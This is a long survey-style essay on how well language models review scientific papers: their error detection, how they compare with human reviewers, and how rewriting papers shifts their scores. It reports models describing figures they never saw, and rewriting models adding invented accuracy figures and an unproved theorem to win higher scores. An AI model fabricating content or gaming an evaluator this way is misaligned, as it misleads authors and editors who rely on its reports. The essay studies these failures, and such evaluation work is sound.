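With the ordinary prompt and text alone, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, and Qwen found 28%. Each of these errors is a contradiction within one sentence. When the reviewer had to compare a number in the abstract or introduction with the results, Pixtral's rate fell to 36% and Qwen's to 1%. Neither model found any reversed trends, with or without figures. A reversed trend such as "accuracy degrades with depth" reads like a normal sentence, so nothing in it prompts a reader to check the table.

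The cross-checking prompt told the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and claims about figures with the images. Overall detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. So the models had missed some errors they were able to find, because an ordinary request for a review didn't lead them to check. They still missed the other 78%, even though the prompt described the kind of check that would reveal many of them.

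Supplying the figures made detection worse, although nine of the errors could not be confirmed without them. Pixtral's detection rate for contradictory numbers fell from 36% to 20%. Those errors were in the text and tables, so the images seem to have interfered with its checking of the rest of the paper. The reviewers did not reliably check any of the figure errors against the figures.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, found a similar effect in the same Qwen model. Of 48 real errors that a reader could find from the text, the model found 4.7% without figures and none with them. Figures helped OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with o3 finding 25.7% of the errors without them and 34.6% with them, so the distraction is a weakness of particular models.

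### Reviews of figures the model never saw

The review form had a field for comments on figures and tables, with instructions to write "not assessable" if the model was given no figures. Half of the text-only reviews described figures anyway.

The papers' text still contained sentences about the figures, and the simplest explanation is that the models turned these into comments. They may also have repeated what reviews typically say about figures. Either way, they were filling in a form without inspecting the figures, so a sentence such as "the figures clearly support the claims" is not evidence that the reviewer looked at them.

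Working from the text rather than the figures can lead a reviewer to defer to stated results. If an edit changes the text to say that a curve rises when the figure shows it falling, such a reviewer will repeat the false description as fact. The same may happen with tables, which the models did receive, but we can't tell that from this result.

Alharbi doesn't break that half down by model or by what the descriptions contained. It could include both descriptions that repeat what the paper says about a plot and descriptions that invent its details, which is more serious.

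### How much rests on these two models

Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025. Qwen was weak at detection even for its time, with the lowest rate of the ten models Son and colleagues tested, 0.4%. o3 had the highest, 21.1%.

Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews. A model may more easily notice the kind of error it would invent, which could explain part of Pixtral's lead over Qwen. Its judging could also matter, because when reviewers notice few errors, a judge that wrongly gives credit in only a few percent of cases can noticeably inflate the measured rate. Alharbi's five disagreements with the judge could be cases where the judge gave credit and Alharbi did not, or the reverse.

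The audit didn't count false alarms, so the cross-checking prompt may have doubled detection partly by making the models flag more problems of every kind, real or not. The models missed most of the errors, but the audit had no human reviewers, so we can't tell whether people would have caught them.

### How many errors people find

The best figures for human reviewers come from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

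The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favoured one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. So the more lenient human reviewers were also more likely to miss errors, though finding a fatal flaw is an obvious reason to reject.

Training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also concludes that training "may slightly improve" error detection. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

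We can't conclude from this that people are two or three times as good as Alharbi's models. Noticing biased randomisation takes knowledge of trial design, and people may be better at that than at the patient reading needed to notice that a paper gives two different speed-ups. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws also has little reason to list six more. In the conference experiment that Dudík describes, almost all the human reviews missed the inserted flaw.

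Papers usually have several reviewers. If three each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find about 64%. The real figure is probably lower because some errors are hard for every reviewer to find.

### Errors that the authors admitted

Inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that researchers make, so other tests use papers with known problems. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) uses 245 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, withdrawn by their authors with a specific explanation. Zhang and Abernethy asked each model to list up to five critical problems and checked whether the list included the one given in the explanation.

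Every paper had a flaw serious enough for withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 identified that flaw in 48% of the papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified it in 11% and 24%, respectively, and reported no problem at all in 65% of the papers when it read the PDFs.

Dycke and Gurevych attributed the rate of around 40% to GPT-4o-mini, but it belongs to o4-mini, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering. Zhang and Abernethy didn't test GPT-4o-mini. Part of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from the models rather than the kind of error.

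The rates also depend heavily on who judges whether a review matches the error. Zhang and Abernethy required two judges to agree. o3 would have found the authors' error in 80% of the PDFs if Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the only judge, and in 50% if o3 had been. In one case the authors had located the error in equation 13, and the reviewing model had criticised an equation without a number. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that the two were the same.

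Zhang and Abernethy asked for errors, while a normal review also has to summarise the paper, list its strengths and give a score. *Beyond Imitation* tested four systems that write full reviews on withdrawn papers from the same test set, and only 2.4% to 16.1% of the reviews named the authors' error. The low rates could come from the models used as well as from the extra tasks. In the closest comparison, scored by the same judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 12% of the errors from PDFs when asked for errors, and a review system built on Claude Sonnet 4 found 16%. This comparison gives no sign that writing a full review lowers the detection rate.

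Son and colleagues used a stricter test, with 91 errors in 83 papers, all acknowledged by the authors. A model had to identify both the problem and its location. o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors, but only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. An unmatched report could still be correct, but the experts who examined two of the papers closely found only one that identified a real new error. In one of those papers, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but both were correct because one was the concentration before mixing and the other was the concentration in the final mixture.

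A later test suggests quick progress on part of this collection. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) covers 29 errors in equations and proofs, and concludes that a single call to a model would have caught more than half of them. Its comparison with the earlier record of 21.1% overstates the improvement, because that was o3's rate on all 91 errors, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in at least one of four attempts.

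### Models from 2026

Three tests with newer models give much higher rates than Alharbi's. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave each model either one sentence asking for a referee report or a 978-line prompt with detailed checking instructions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers.

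| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics, one sentence | 60.5% | 36.7% | 11.9% |
| The same papers, long prompt | 61.3% | 53.3% | 37.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning, one sentence | 63.9% | 43.9% | 11.1% |
| The same papers, long prompt | 81.1% | 72.2% | 51.1% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, single pass | 59.8% | 54.3% | |
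| Litvak | 66–71% | | 42% |

GPT-5.5 found roughly 60% or more of the inserted errors in every test. With the one-sentence prompt, it found 80% of the errors in numbers in both fields, and these errors are the closest counterpart to Alharbi's contradictory figures. So Alharbi's 12.1% doesn't apply to the best models of 2026.

However, newer models don't always find more errors. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 13% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning, no better than Alharbi's much older Pixtral. The long prompt raised both figures to 58%, so the model could evidently find many of these errors but didn't look for them when asked for an ordinary referee report. It was also one of the more lenient models in the score comparisons.

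Training small models on human reviews didn't help here either. Two such models found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

A model that objected to everything would also catch the inserted errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues had the models review the papers without those errors too. For most systems, less than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other models and automated tools made these judgements, and the only human check covered one paper and didn't include false alarms.

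Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5's best run found 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42 errors with 203 comments. An author who received either set would have to work out which comments to take seriously.

### Why some errors are harder to find

How often a reviewer finds an error depends on the kind of error, but the labels that studies use are a poor guide to difficulty. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5 found 46% of small edits to equations and 67% of false claims in a single pass. With the one-sentence prompt, it caught 74% to 78% of the mathematical errors in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. Those errors ranged from a wrong sign in a minor term to equations whose units make no sense, so the two studies' sets of "mathematical errors" are not equally difficult. Some of the small edits may also not have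 been errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* had people audit a sample, and the invalid and ambiguous cases were concentrated in changed numbers and claims about experiments.

An error's position in the argument is a better predictor of whether reviewers catch it. *Beyond Imitation* measures how many steps separated each of 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers from one of the paper's main claims. When a contradiction affected a main claim, at least one of the best system's four reviews per paper caught it more than 70% of the time. Detection rates fell with distance for every system. One likely reason is that papers repeat their main claims in several places, so a reviewer has more chances to notice that one version disagrees. A reversed trend halfway through the results may contradict only one table.

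Finding other errors requires knowledge from outside the paper. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the false statements about cited work in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the difference to more of the machine-learning errors being recognisable from general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and to the models seeming to know that literature better. This partly supports Dycke and Gurevych's suggestion that models detect errors more easily when they can recall the correct version. To catch the rest, a reviewer has to open the cited paper, as some tools that check claims one at a time do.

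Errors made by deleting text are the hardest to find, because they leave nothing to object to. The models found Litvak's first set of errors at once, and Litvak had to delete text to make the test harder. Together, the systems found 93 of the final 100 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about pre-registration (a public record of the planned analysis) and about having reported every measure. No system flagged the missing statements, without which readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked.

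A paper can also be internally consistent and still be false. In *BadScientist* (2025), LLM reviewers often gave acceptance-level scores to papers with no experiments behind them, sometimes despite having expressed doubts about them.

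## What reviews talk about, and whether better wording raises the score

LLM reviewers have given good scores to papers with no experiments behind them, which suggests that they judge how a paper is written more than what it contains. Yet their reviews criticise the writing less often than human reviews do. Wording does affect their scores, but mainly through how strongly a paper presents its claims and evidence. Fancier prose makes almost no difference.

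### Models criticise the writing less than people do

In their 12-model benchmark, Li and colleagues sorted the strengths and weaknesses in each review into six topics: novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility and everything else. They then compared each topic's share of the weaknesses in LLM and human reviews.

Nearly all the models listed proportionally fewer weaknesses about clarity than people did. The gap was 15.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20.4 for GPT-5-mini, so clarity must account for at least a fifth of the weaknesses that people listed. Several models listed proportionally more weaknesses about reproducibility than people did, and the largest gap was 13.1 points, for GPT-4.1-mini.

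The prompt could explain the extra comments on reproducibility. It asked the models to assess papers under these six headings, and a model given a reproducibility heading is likely to write something under it. But the prompt also included a clarity heading, and the models still commented on clarity less than people did.

However, a topic's share also depends on how many other points a review makes. The average human review was 155 words long, while the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516. If a model's review has one complaint about clarity in a list of ten, clarity gets a smaller share than in a human review with one in a list of four, even if the complaint is the same.

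Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez didn't use set headings. They grouped the weaknesses in the human and LLM reviews by similarity of meaning, which produced 14 themes. Weak or missing comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat, were particularly common in the LLM reviews. People more often raised computing costs. Only one of the 14 themes was about poor writing. (The boundaries between themes are somewhat arbitrary, because the statistical measures did not point to one clear number of groups.)

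### Few complaints about novelty

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, studied what models leave out of their reviews. They compared eight older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with expert reviewers on 676 rejected ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024. They took the experts' main points from the meta-reviews and filled in details from the individual reviews. Another model labelled each point by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by its aspect, such as validity, clarity or novelty.

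The experts spread their points fairly evenly over validity, novelty and clarity, while the models concentrated on validity. The models often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it. A reviewer who accepted the claims of novelty in a paper's introduction would show the same pattern, because disputing them requires knowing or looking up who had the idea before. Shin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

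The experts also raised about twice as many weaknesses as strengths, while the models listed roughly equal numbers of each. Part of this difference arises because a meta-review of a rejected paper has to justify the rejection. But the models also made about the same number of points whatever the paper contained, much as some models gave similar scores to good and bad papers.

### Asking for experiments without checking any

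These counts classify comments by topic and don't measure whether a comment is correct or how much checking it took. That is why the models can comment mostly on methods and experiments, yet miss many of the contradictions in them in the error-detection tests. "The paper needs another baseline" and "the table contradicts the abstract" would both count as criticism of the experiments, but a reviewer can make the first comment after a glance at the list of methods and has to compare numbers to make the second.

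A model can agree closely with experts about which topics to raise while reading little of the papers. Shin and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which is high only if a model raises most of the points that the experts raise and few that they don't. For criticism of the experiments, F1 was between 0.81 and 0.86 for DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Llama 3.1 405B. But if the experts criticised the experiments in 75% of the papers, a model that did so for every paper, without opening any, would have an F1 of 0.86.

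Some comments in LLM reviews fit almost any paper. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers and searched the reviews for repeated phrases. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers and "how sensitive is the method to the choice of" in its reviews of 13.3%. GPT-5.1 wrote "there is no comparison to" in its reviews of 10.0%.

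In samples of real ICLR reviews, no phrase of this length appeared in more than 1% of reviews. The comparison is partly unfair because many people wrote those reviews, and one person reviewing 60 papers would repeat themselves too. But no phrase passed 1% even among the real reviews that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated, so much of the repetition probably comes from using one model with one prompt.

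Another shortcut is to repeat limitations the authors have already admitted. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ye and colleagues that LLMs were 4.5 times more likely than people to do this. A review made up of such points can be critical and accurate even if the reviewer hasn't checked any of the results.

### Rewriting papers to raise their scores

Topic counts can't show what affects a score, because a reviewer may not mention everything that influenced it. A better test is to change a paper's writing but not its research, then compare the scores.

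Baumann and colleagues tested this on the same 60 randomly chosen papers. An LLM reviewed each paper, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 used the review to rewrite the paper for a higher score, and the same LLM then scored the new version. They tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did.

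The automatic rewrites, which cost about $0.25 per paper, raised LLM reviewers' scores by slightly more than the 0.37 points authors gained from human reviewers by answering their reviews at ICLR 2025. The selection effect can't easily explain the rise, because the papers were sampled at random rather than picked for their low scores.

The revisions may have changed more than the writing. Baumann and colleagues compared the old and new versions of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts. But one paper had gained an ablation study with invented accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem that the original did not prove. If the reviewer gave credit for these additions, it was deferring to false results, which is a more serious fault than responding to style. Five papers chosen for their large gains can't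 show how common such inventions were.

Baumann and colleagues also counted words in all 60 papers. The rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". This is a net gain of only 23 hedging words and about 10 words of emphasis per paper. These words are a sign that the tone changed, but they are unlikely to have raised the scores by themselves.

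Some papers may also have become better. The rewriting model had a list of complaints, and explaining an unclear step is a legitimate answer to one of them. To find out, people would have to rate both versions without knowing which was which. (Baumann and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 review their own submission, and the resulting review lists the lack of such ratings as a weakness.)

### Which kind of wording matters

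Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran a larger experiment with better controls. They took 120 ICLR 2026 papers, 20 from each of six bands of human rating, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write two opposite versions of each paper along each of six dimensions, for instance one with bolder claims and one with more cautious ones. The same model wrote both versions, so the gap between their scores can't come from the mere fact of being rewritten. Five models scored the versions under both a standard prompt and a strict one.

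| What the rewrite changed | Change in score, stronger version | Change in score, weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported results and comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Boldness of the claims, including novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
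| Sophistication of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The changes are averages over both rewriting models, all five reviewers and both prompts, compared with the original paper.

More sophisticated prose had almost no effect on scores, much as Dycke and Gurevych's harmless edits barely changed the average. Emphasizing the results more and making bolder claims did affect scores. They also made a paper more likely to get a 6 or higher, by 13 percentage points for emphasis and 12 for boldness.

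Versions that tied their claims more closely to the tested settings scored 0.29 points lower, a drop about twice as large as the gain from broader claims. An LLM reviewer may therefore penalise authors for the restraint that sound reporting requires.

Emphasis and boldness moved the sub-scores for soundness and contribution more than the one for presentation. A reviewer who relies on the authors to say what is new could reasonably give a lower contribution score to a paper that claims less. But the reviewers also rated the experiments as sounder when the paper presented them more emphatically and boldly, which this reasoning doesn't justify, because the methods and results were supposed to be the same in both versions.

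Here too, the rewriting may have changed the content. Automatic checks covered items such as citations, equations, figure files and code, but preserving the meaning of the text relied only on instructions to the rewriting model.

The strict prompt told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average score of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93, but there is no sign that it made reviewers less sensitive to presentation. The score gap for emphasis on results rose from 0.46 with the standard prompt to 0.72 with the strict one, and the gap for boldness rose from 0.47 to 0.61. These increases may not mean much, because the effect of the strict prompt differed between reviewers.

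### Low scores that rise after any rewrite

Rewriting tended to raise low initial scores and reduce high ones. With the standard prompt, putting more emphasis on the evidence raised scores by 1.05 points for papers that had started between 1 and 3, but lowered them by 0.19 points for papers that had started at 8 or above.

The weak papers' larger gains are more likely due to the selection effect than to better presentation helping them most. Li, Wang and colleagues also suggest this effect as a partial cause. When they sorted the papers by human rating instead of the model's own first score, the weak papers did not consistently gain more than the strong ones. So an author who rewrites a paper after a bad LLM review and gets a better score can't assume that the rewrite was responsible.

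Li, Wang and colleagues also combined all six favourable changes in one rewrite. This raised scores by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. On average, giving the rewriting model a review was no better than having it rewrite the paper a second time without one.

GPT-5.5's tiny gain is surprising, since older GPT models raised scores by 0.45 points in Baumann and colleagues' study. This may be because Li, Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, values and findings, which left less room to invent results. The two studies also used different reviewers, so comparing them can't establish the reason.

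### Papers that a model wrote from scratch

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared whole papers written by humans with whole papers written by LLMs. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed both sets. The LLM-written paper got the higher score in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one in 26%. Human annotators did not share this preference.

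DeepSeek-R1's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores on another 100 ICLR papers, so it was not an obviously poor reviewer. However, that sample contained only papers with clearly low or clearly high ratings, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

Li, Gu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's preference for LLM-written papers partly to style, because those papers were more concise, with more varied vocabulary and more complex language. But the two papers in each pair reported different research, and the LLM-written ones reported results that the model had predicted, because running the experiments would have taken too long. Predicted results are probably tidier than real ones, so DeepSeek-R1 may have preferred the tidier results rather than the prose.

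To isolate the effect of style, a model would have to write up the human authors' own research. The rewriting experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues comes close to this, and it does not support a general preference for LLM prose. With such a preference, both the stronger and the weaker rewrites should have scored higher than the originals, but the average change over all 12 kinds of rewrite was +0.003 points with the standard prompt and +0.020 with the strict one. One reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the rewrites about 0.2 points lower than the originals. Some of the originals may already have contained LLM-polished text, which would hide part of any preference. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that apparent favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers mostly disappears when they compare reviews of the same paper.

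*LLM-REVal* also describes a bias against certain subjects. DeepSeek-R1 kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness, even after several rounds of revision, although human annotators considered these papers valuable.

### Length

LLMs that judge other kinds of text often rate longer answers higher, so they might also give longer papers higher scores. But longer papers often contain more experiments, proofs and detail, so a correlation between length and score would not by itself show a bias. A better test would add or remove repetition in a paper and compare the scores.

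Length is unlikely to explain the 0.45-point rise that Baumann and colleagues found, because their instructions were to keep each paper within about 5% of its original length. Extra content isn't always necessary for a high score. According to Li, Gu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues found in 2024 that LLM reviewers inflated the scores of submissions with little substance.

### Whether people respond to wording too

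Human reviewers are supposed to care about writing to some extent. ICLR asks them for a presentation score, and a reviewer who can't follow a proof can't check it. It would be troubling if human reviewers, like the models, rated the same experiments as sounder when the paper stressed them more. The rewriting experiments don't test this, because only models scored the papers.

*LLM-REVal* offers some indirect evidence. Its human annotators did not prefer the LLM-written papers, but fluent prose may still have influenced them if they also noticed faults that outweighed it. They did see improvements in papers that an LLM had revised in response to LLM reviews. So when rewriting raises an LLM reviewer's score, part of the increase may reflect improvements that people would also recognise.

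Baumann and colleagues argue that even if people are as easy to influence as models, human weaknesses do less damage because reviewers differ in taste and expertise. A trick that works on one person may fail on another, whereas the same kind of rewrite raised scores from all three models they tested. The newer experiment only partly supports this. Its five models mostly preferred the same versions, which emphasized results more and made bolder and broader claims, but they disagreed more about which papers gained from rewriting than about which papers were good.

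## Experts judge AI and human reviews side by side

Rewriting experiments show what changes an LLM reviewer's score, but not whether its comments are useful to an author. In several 2026 studies, experts compared the comments in AI and human reviews and often judged the AI reviews better. These studies are the best evidence that current LLM reviewers are not superficial. But most involve no scores and no known errors, so they can't establish whether the models are lenient or defer to stated results.

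### Rating 2,960 criticisms one at a time

The most detailed comparison is by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They split the reviews of 82 papers into 2,960 criticisms and had 45 scientists rate every one, which took 469 hours. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

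They rated three things in order:

- Correctness: whether the problem really exists in the paper and the reviewer describes it clearly.
- Significance, for correct criticisms only: 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it is marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out.
- Evidence, for correct criticisms with a significance of at least 1: whether the reviewer supported the point well enough.

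Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, has a significance of 2 and comes with enough evidence.

The human reviews were the official first-round reports. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the version of each paper posted before peer review. They had far more material and tools than the models in most of the scoring studies. Each could open the paper's text, figures and supplementary files, run commands, and read the authors' code, which was available for 74% of the papers. They could also search the web, although Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' sites to hide the published papers and their reviews. Some of the papers date from 2020, so the models may have seen both in training. The prompt asked for at most five criticisms, each supported by quotations from the paper, the code or other sources.

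### More significant criticisms, but fewer correct ones

For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst of the human reviews.

| | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
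| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the top-rated human (p = 0.009), and the other two did about as well as that human. All three were clearly better than the lowest-rated human.

The combined measure favours short reviews, though. Human reviewers averaged about nine criticisms each, including small ones that lower the share rated fully positive. Kim and colleagues describe the AI reviewers' limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar, but a reviewer who has to choose five will presumably drop the weakest. Going by the study's totals, the top-rated human made about 5.0 fully positive criticisms per assessment, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for the lowest-rated human. The evidence ratings also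 partly reflect the prompt, because only the AI reviewers were told to support every point with quotations.

The scientists also judged whole reviews. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of the papers, and the other two models did so on about 30%. Most papers had three human reviewers, and a fourth of similar quality would beat the best of the three only about 25% of the time. That fourth reviewer would beat the worst of the three about 75% of the time, while GPT-5.2 matched or beat the lowest-rated human on 73% of the papers and the other models did so on 60% to 69%. So GPT-5.2 wrote the best review of a paper more often than a typical human reviewer would, but all three models also wrote the worst one at least as often as a typical human reviewer would.

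The individual ratings are noisy. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but two people who each called a random 89% of the criticisms correct would agree about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure of agreement that is less affected by such lopsided ratings, which is high here, at 0.82. The two scientists agreed on significance, which has three levels, only 59.9% of the time. This noise mostly averages out over thousands of criticisms, but "correct" here means that one or two specialists accepted the criticism.

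### Three AI reviewers who make the same points

Kim and colleagues also paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on how many points each review makes. Two reviewers who make the same four points produce 16 pairs, of which 4 match (25%), while two who make the same nine points produce 81 pairs, of which 9 match (11%). The AI reviews averaged about four points and the human ones about nine. So 21% means that two AI reviewers made nearly all the same points, while 3% means that two humans shared between a quarter and a third of theirs.

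It therefore makes sense to add one AI reviewer to a group of people, but not to replace the whole group with AI reviewers. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did (25.8%). Three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that a human had criticised, but raised only 46.3% of the human criticisms. However, 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those correct.

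### Too strict about small things

The scientists could also comment in their own words, and Kim and colleagues sorted their complaints about AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps that material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments objected to demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

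In 37 comments, the scientists objected that a reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air quality in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines on the correction. This is the opposite of deference to stated results, but both errors could occur because a reviewer loses track of a long paper, missing a correction in one case and a contradiction in the other.

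### King and Worthington's comparison with paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) make the much bolder claim that AI reviews now beat expert human ones "by every measure we could construct". Their working paper appeared in October and has not yet been peer reviewed.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. King directs the institute that runs it and, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, had expected the study to justify using human reviewers. The sample included all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

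Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had only the paper and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. The second time, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web.

GPT-5.5, from a different company, was the main judge. It ranked the two reviews in each pair overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, weaknesses and communication, and scored each review from 0 to 10 (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times. Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that one review in each came from a model.

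In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), the editors preferred the AI review to the human one in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate.

Ten pairs is a small sample, but the editors fairly clearly preferred the AI reviews. Even if all four votes for human reviews were cast on only two pairs, the AI review would still have won a majority in the other eight.

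GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues automated their rating procedure with a model as the judge. The model rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the scientists rated 60% that way. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The two sets of papers differ slightly, but an AI judge can apparently rate one model's criticisms much more favorably than experts do, but not another's.

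The two studies also disagree about accuracy, since Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer did. King and Worthington used a newer Claude model, which may have made fewer mistakes. But they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript, which can miss the kind of mistake that specialists complained about most. For example, the complaint about the CERN paper described the paper accurately, and only someone who knows the field would see why it was a bad criticism.

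None of King and Worthington's measures tests leniency. rapidPeer tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, and the study compares no scores or recommendations. The measures don't test deference directly either. A review that repeated a false result from the abstract would pass the check for incorrect claims, because the result is in the paper. A judge might give a review credit under "methods" or "weaknesses" for noticing a contradiction, but nobody had established which contradictions the papers contained.

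### Musgrave's objection and other criticisms

Musgrave, a political scientist, argues in his newsletter that King and Worthington overclaim. He says a small, limited sample can't support the conclusion that AI "dominates" human review. He also objects that the judges hadn't seen the papers, so they could judge the form of a review but not its scholarship. He adds that no placebo test separated form from substance. He also argues that a fixed list of criteria rewards thoroughness, while the best human reviewers concentrate on the few points that matter.

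King and Worthington did try to separate form from substance, contrary to Musgrave's claim. In a later check, they gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript, and Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. Turner says the advantage also held among reviews of similar length. But the manuscript and style checks both relied on an AI judge, and a better placebo would keep the AI review's style while replacing its criticisms with plausible but mistaken ones. If the judge still preferred that review, it would be favoring form over substance.

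His point about thoroughness is stronger. rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive, so the comparison is fair for that service. But a journal editor may prefer a reviewer who identifies the paper's one fatal flaw and says little else, and that reviewer would lose in most of the seven areas.

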